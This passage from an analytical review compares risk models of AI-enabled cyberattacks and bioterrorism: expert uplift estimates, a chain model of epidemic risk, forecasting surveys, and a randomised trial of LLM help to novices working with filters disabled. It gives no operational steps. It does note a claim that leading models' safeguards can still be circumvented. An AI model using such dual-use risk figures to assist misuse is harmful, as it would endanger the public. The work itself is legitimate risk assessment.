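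For every input, each expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and a confidence that the truth lies between those two values. The team fits a distribution to these answers and draws from it repeatedly. The main result is the average yearly loss with AI divided by the average without it. The error bars cover only the middle half of the distribution, so they are much narrower than a 90% range. For the human experts, the average lies above that middle half because a few very large losses pull it up.

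To allow for dependence, the simulation takes all its inputs for each draw from one expert, so an expert who is pessimistic about everything stays pessimistic throughout. Mixing experts would let their leanings cancel and make the range too narrow. Experts also estimate each step assuming the previous one succeeded. This works if nobody can reach a step without passing all the earlier ones, and if the experts keep that in mind. In the six-stage example from the previous section, updating only on the latest stage gives 14%, updating on all earlier stages gives 27%, and not updating gives 4.7%.

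The AI systems available in late 2025 raised the expected loss in seven of the nine models and lowered it in the other two, which covered espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies. One reason given for the decreases was that AI tools might mislead skilled attackers. Another was a statistical artefact. The estimators often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline, and removing a long upper tail lowers the average.

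Nine human specialists supplied the uplift figures for only one of the nine risk models, which covers ransomware attacks on small companies. For the other eight, the team had a language model play five invented experts, and one specialist checked the answers for implausible values. Where both kinds of estimate exist, the humans expected a much larger increase in risk, in some cases more than ten times as large. The eight simulated results may therefore be too low, though nobody knows whether the humans were right. Murray and colleagues call their numbers illustrative and advise against basing decisions on the exact values.

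### Two estimates of epidemic risk

In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) modelled one narrow scenario, in which an individual or very small group deliberately causes an epidemic. His chain has six inputs: the number of people with the relevant education and money, the share with enough laboratory skill, the share who would get past practical obstacles, the share who would try in a given year, the chance that an attempt starts an epidemic, and the deaths if it does.

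He then assumed that a future AI system would help with planning and raise the share of science graduates with the necessary skill by ten percentage points, and that nobody would add new safeguards.

| | Baseline | With the assumed AI system |
|---|---|---|
| People able to make a virus | 89,000 (23,000–405,000) | 981,000 (206,000–4.87 million) |
| Chance of an epidemic per year | 0.15% (0.02–1.4%) | 1.05% (0.15–12.75%) |
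| Expected deaths per year | 2,000 (146–35,000) | 14,000 (1,200–305,000) |

The inputs are again distributions, mostly lognormal, and the ranges run from the 5th to the 95th percentile of the results. The central figures are medians, although the last row is labelled as expected deaths. If the results are roughly lognormal, then with ranges this wide, the means are about four times the medians. The AI system would then add nearly 50,000 expected deaths a year instead of 12,000, and a few extreme outcomes would account for much of the difference.

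Righetti adjusted for some of the dependence by hand. When he raised the graduates' skill, he also doubled the share who would attempt an attack, because people who expect to succeed are more likely to try. In a separate test, expected deaths stayed below 10,000 a year when he raised only the graduates' skill, to 10%, and below 33,000 when he raised only their rate of attempts, to one per million. Raising both pushed the figure above 100,000. He warns that leaving out such interactions could make an estimate much too low.

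Six specialists and five superforecasters reviewed Righetti's model and entered their own inputs. Their median chance of an epidemic rose from 0.1% to 0.6% a year, a little below his. They had read his draft first, so their agreement with him is not fully independent, and some of the reviewers' individual ranges did not overlap. Several reviewers overruled the product of their inputs, as they were allowed to, but the product was usually close to their final estimate. For AI takeover, by contrast, superforecasters' direct estimate was five times the product of their inputs. Righetti's reviewers saw the product before giving a final estimate, which may explain the difference.

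In *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts and 22 skilled forecasters to estimate the chance that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028, rather than most of the steps leading to it. They also asked for the same chance if AI reached certain capabilities. The experts' median estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems.

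Each answer is a single probability that has to cover all the later links. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, plots 95% intervals around these medians. The intervals indicate how much each median might change with a different sample of experts, not how uncertain the risk is. The 1.5% also doesn't isolate the effect of the capability, because if AI reached that score by early 2026, it would probably be improving quickly in other ways too.

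The experts thought safeguards could remove most of the added risk. Their median forecast was 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make an influenza virus. It fell to 0.4%, removing about nine-tenths of the increase, if developers also kept their models closed and resistant to misuse and suppliers of genetic material had to screen customers and orders.

Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model did so by April 2025. Taken at face value, the experts' answers implied that the risk was now 1.5%. But when the institute later surveyed a different panel, using a slightly broader definition of an outbreak, the median estimate was again 0.3%. The second panel may have been less worried, or a high test score may have seemed less alarming once a model had achieved it.

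### A trial that measured one link

Test scores matter to these chains only if they translate into practical help. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a randomised trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience. The participants worked alone for eight weeks in the summer of 2025 on tasks that stood in for making a virus. Everyone could use the internet, and half could also use leading language models with their safety filters switched off.

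Four of the 77 people with language models (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 with the internet only (6.6%). With so few successes, the 95% interval for the ratio of these rates was 0.24 to 2.62. When the team pooled results across tasks, it estimated that the models multiplied success on a typical task by 1.42, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. These results are consistent with anything from some hindrance to more than a doubling, but they are strong evidence against a tenfold gain from those models. The language-model group got further on average and was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the team tracked. Some of its members might have finished if given more time.

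Applying a ratio of 2.62 to the trial's 6.6% success rate would give a gain of almost 11 percentage points, so the trial doesn't quite rule out the ten-point gain in Righetti's scenario. His baseline was lower, however. He assumed that about 1% of science graduates already had the skill, so adding ten points made them 11 times as likely to have it. Starting from 6.6%, the same gain would multiply success by only 2.5. The comparison is loose because the trial supplied a fully equipped laboratory and its tasks covered only part of the job. The sources also overlap, since Righetti is an author of both the trial and the expert study.

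The Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 superforecasters and specialists to predict the results before their release. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, compares the median predictions with the outcome.

| | Internet only | With language models |
|---|---|---|
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
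| All forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |

The virologists made the worst predictions despite knowing the most about the work, though there were only 17 of them. Models that rely on specialists' guesses about this link may therefore have overestimated both the baseline and the uplift.

Learning the result changed the overall risk estimate much less than the estimate for this link. Among the 65 people who answered again, the median estimate of the chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, and 30 of them didn't change their forecast. The panel also estimated the risk given hypothetical results from future trials. The median was 0.3% if 5% of people with language models succeeded, 0.7% if 25% did, and 1.3% if 50% did. These answers roughly fit a model in which a third of the risk rises in proportion to novices' skill and the rest doesn't depend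 on it. That is plausible because the definition of an outbreak included laboratory accidents.

Developers have since released much more capable models, and no comparable trial of 2026 models appears to have been published. The trial is therefore good evidence about mid-2025 systems but only a starting point for estimates about current ones. The panel expected a success rate of 7% with language models if the trial were repeated in 2026, rising to 11% by 2030.

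### Safeguards applied as a precaution

Developers usually have to decide on safeguards before anyone has measured uplift. According to Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), several companies identify how AI could enable serious cyberattacks, design tests for the relevant capabilities, and add safeguards where necessary. When the tests can't rule out a dangerous capability, a developer may apply the safeguards as a precaution.

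It is harder to show that a model lacks a capability than to show that it has one. A model may fail a test because the testers used it badly, and users may find better methods after release. Trials with people are also slow. The one by Hong and colleagues ended in August 2025, and its results appeared the following February. Suppose a developer thinks there is a one in five chance that a new model has the capabilities in Righetti's scenario. On Righetti's central figures, releasing it without safeguards would add about 2,400 expected deaths a year. That could justify spending a considerable amount on safeguards even though the model probably lacks the capabilities.

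Taking the precaution means treating one link, the AI system's capability, as if it were at its upper end. This gives no information about how many people would try to misuse the system, how often they would succeed or how much damage they would do, so it is a bound on one link rather than a forecast of harm. In the example above, an analyst who entered the capability as certain would overstate the expected deaths fivefold.

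Murray and colleagues criticise thresholds of this kind for triggering safeguards without measuring risk, so nobody can tell how much the safeguards reduce the danger or whether they are enough. A misuse model could help answer those questions, but a threshold still works when the later links in the chain are too uncertain for anyone to agree on a number.

### Too high or too low

Critics who think misuse models exaggerate can point to links that the analysts set at or near their maximum. The cyber models assume that attackers have unrestricted access to AI and that defenders add no new defenses. Murray's team argues that people can still get around the safeguards on leading models and that attackers adopt new tools faster than defenders. A model that keeps both assumptions while looking several years ahead tends to overestimate harm, even though both claims may be true today. Righetti's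 main scenario also leaves out new safeguards, because he wanted to show how much they would help.

There are also good reasons to think the estimates are too low. Each model covers a small part of the danger, and there is no baseline to multiply for attacks that AI makes possible for the first time. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, which models one more cyber scenario, notes that few published models explain how AI's hacking skills might cause harm. Most routes to harm therefore have no estimate. Damage per attack probably also has a long upper tail, which experts find hard to judge when they give an average and a range.

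Forecasters have erred in opposite directions on neighbouring links in the chain from test scores to practical skill. They expected AI to take years longer than it did to match top virologists, and they overestimated how much mid-2025 models would help novices in the trial. These errors partly offset each other, so correcting only one could make the final estimate worse.

Analysts can check cyber estimates against experience because attacks happen every year. If a model predicted a tenfold rise in losses and reported losses barely changed, at least one of its links would probably be wrong, although many victims never report attacks. Analysts can't check an epidemic risk of 0.15% a year this way, because even a risk ten times as high would most likely produce no epidemic for decades.
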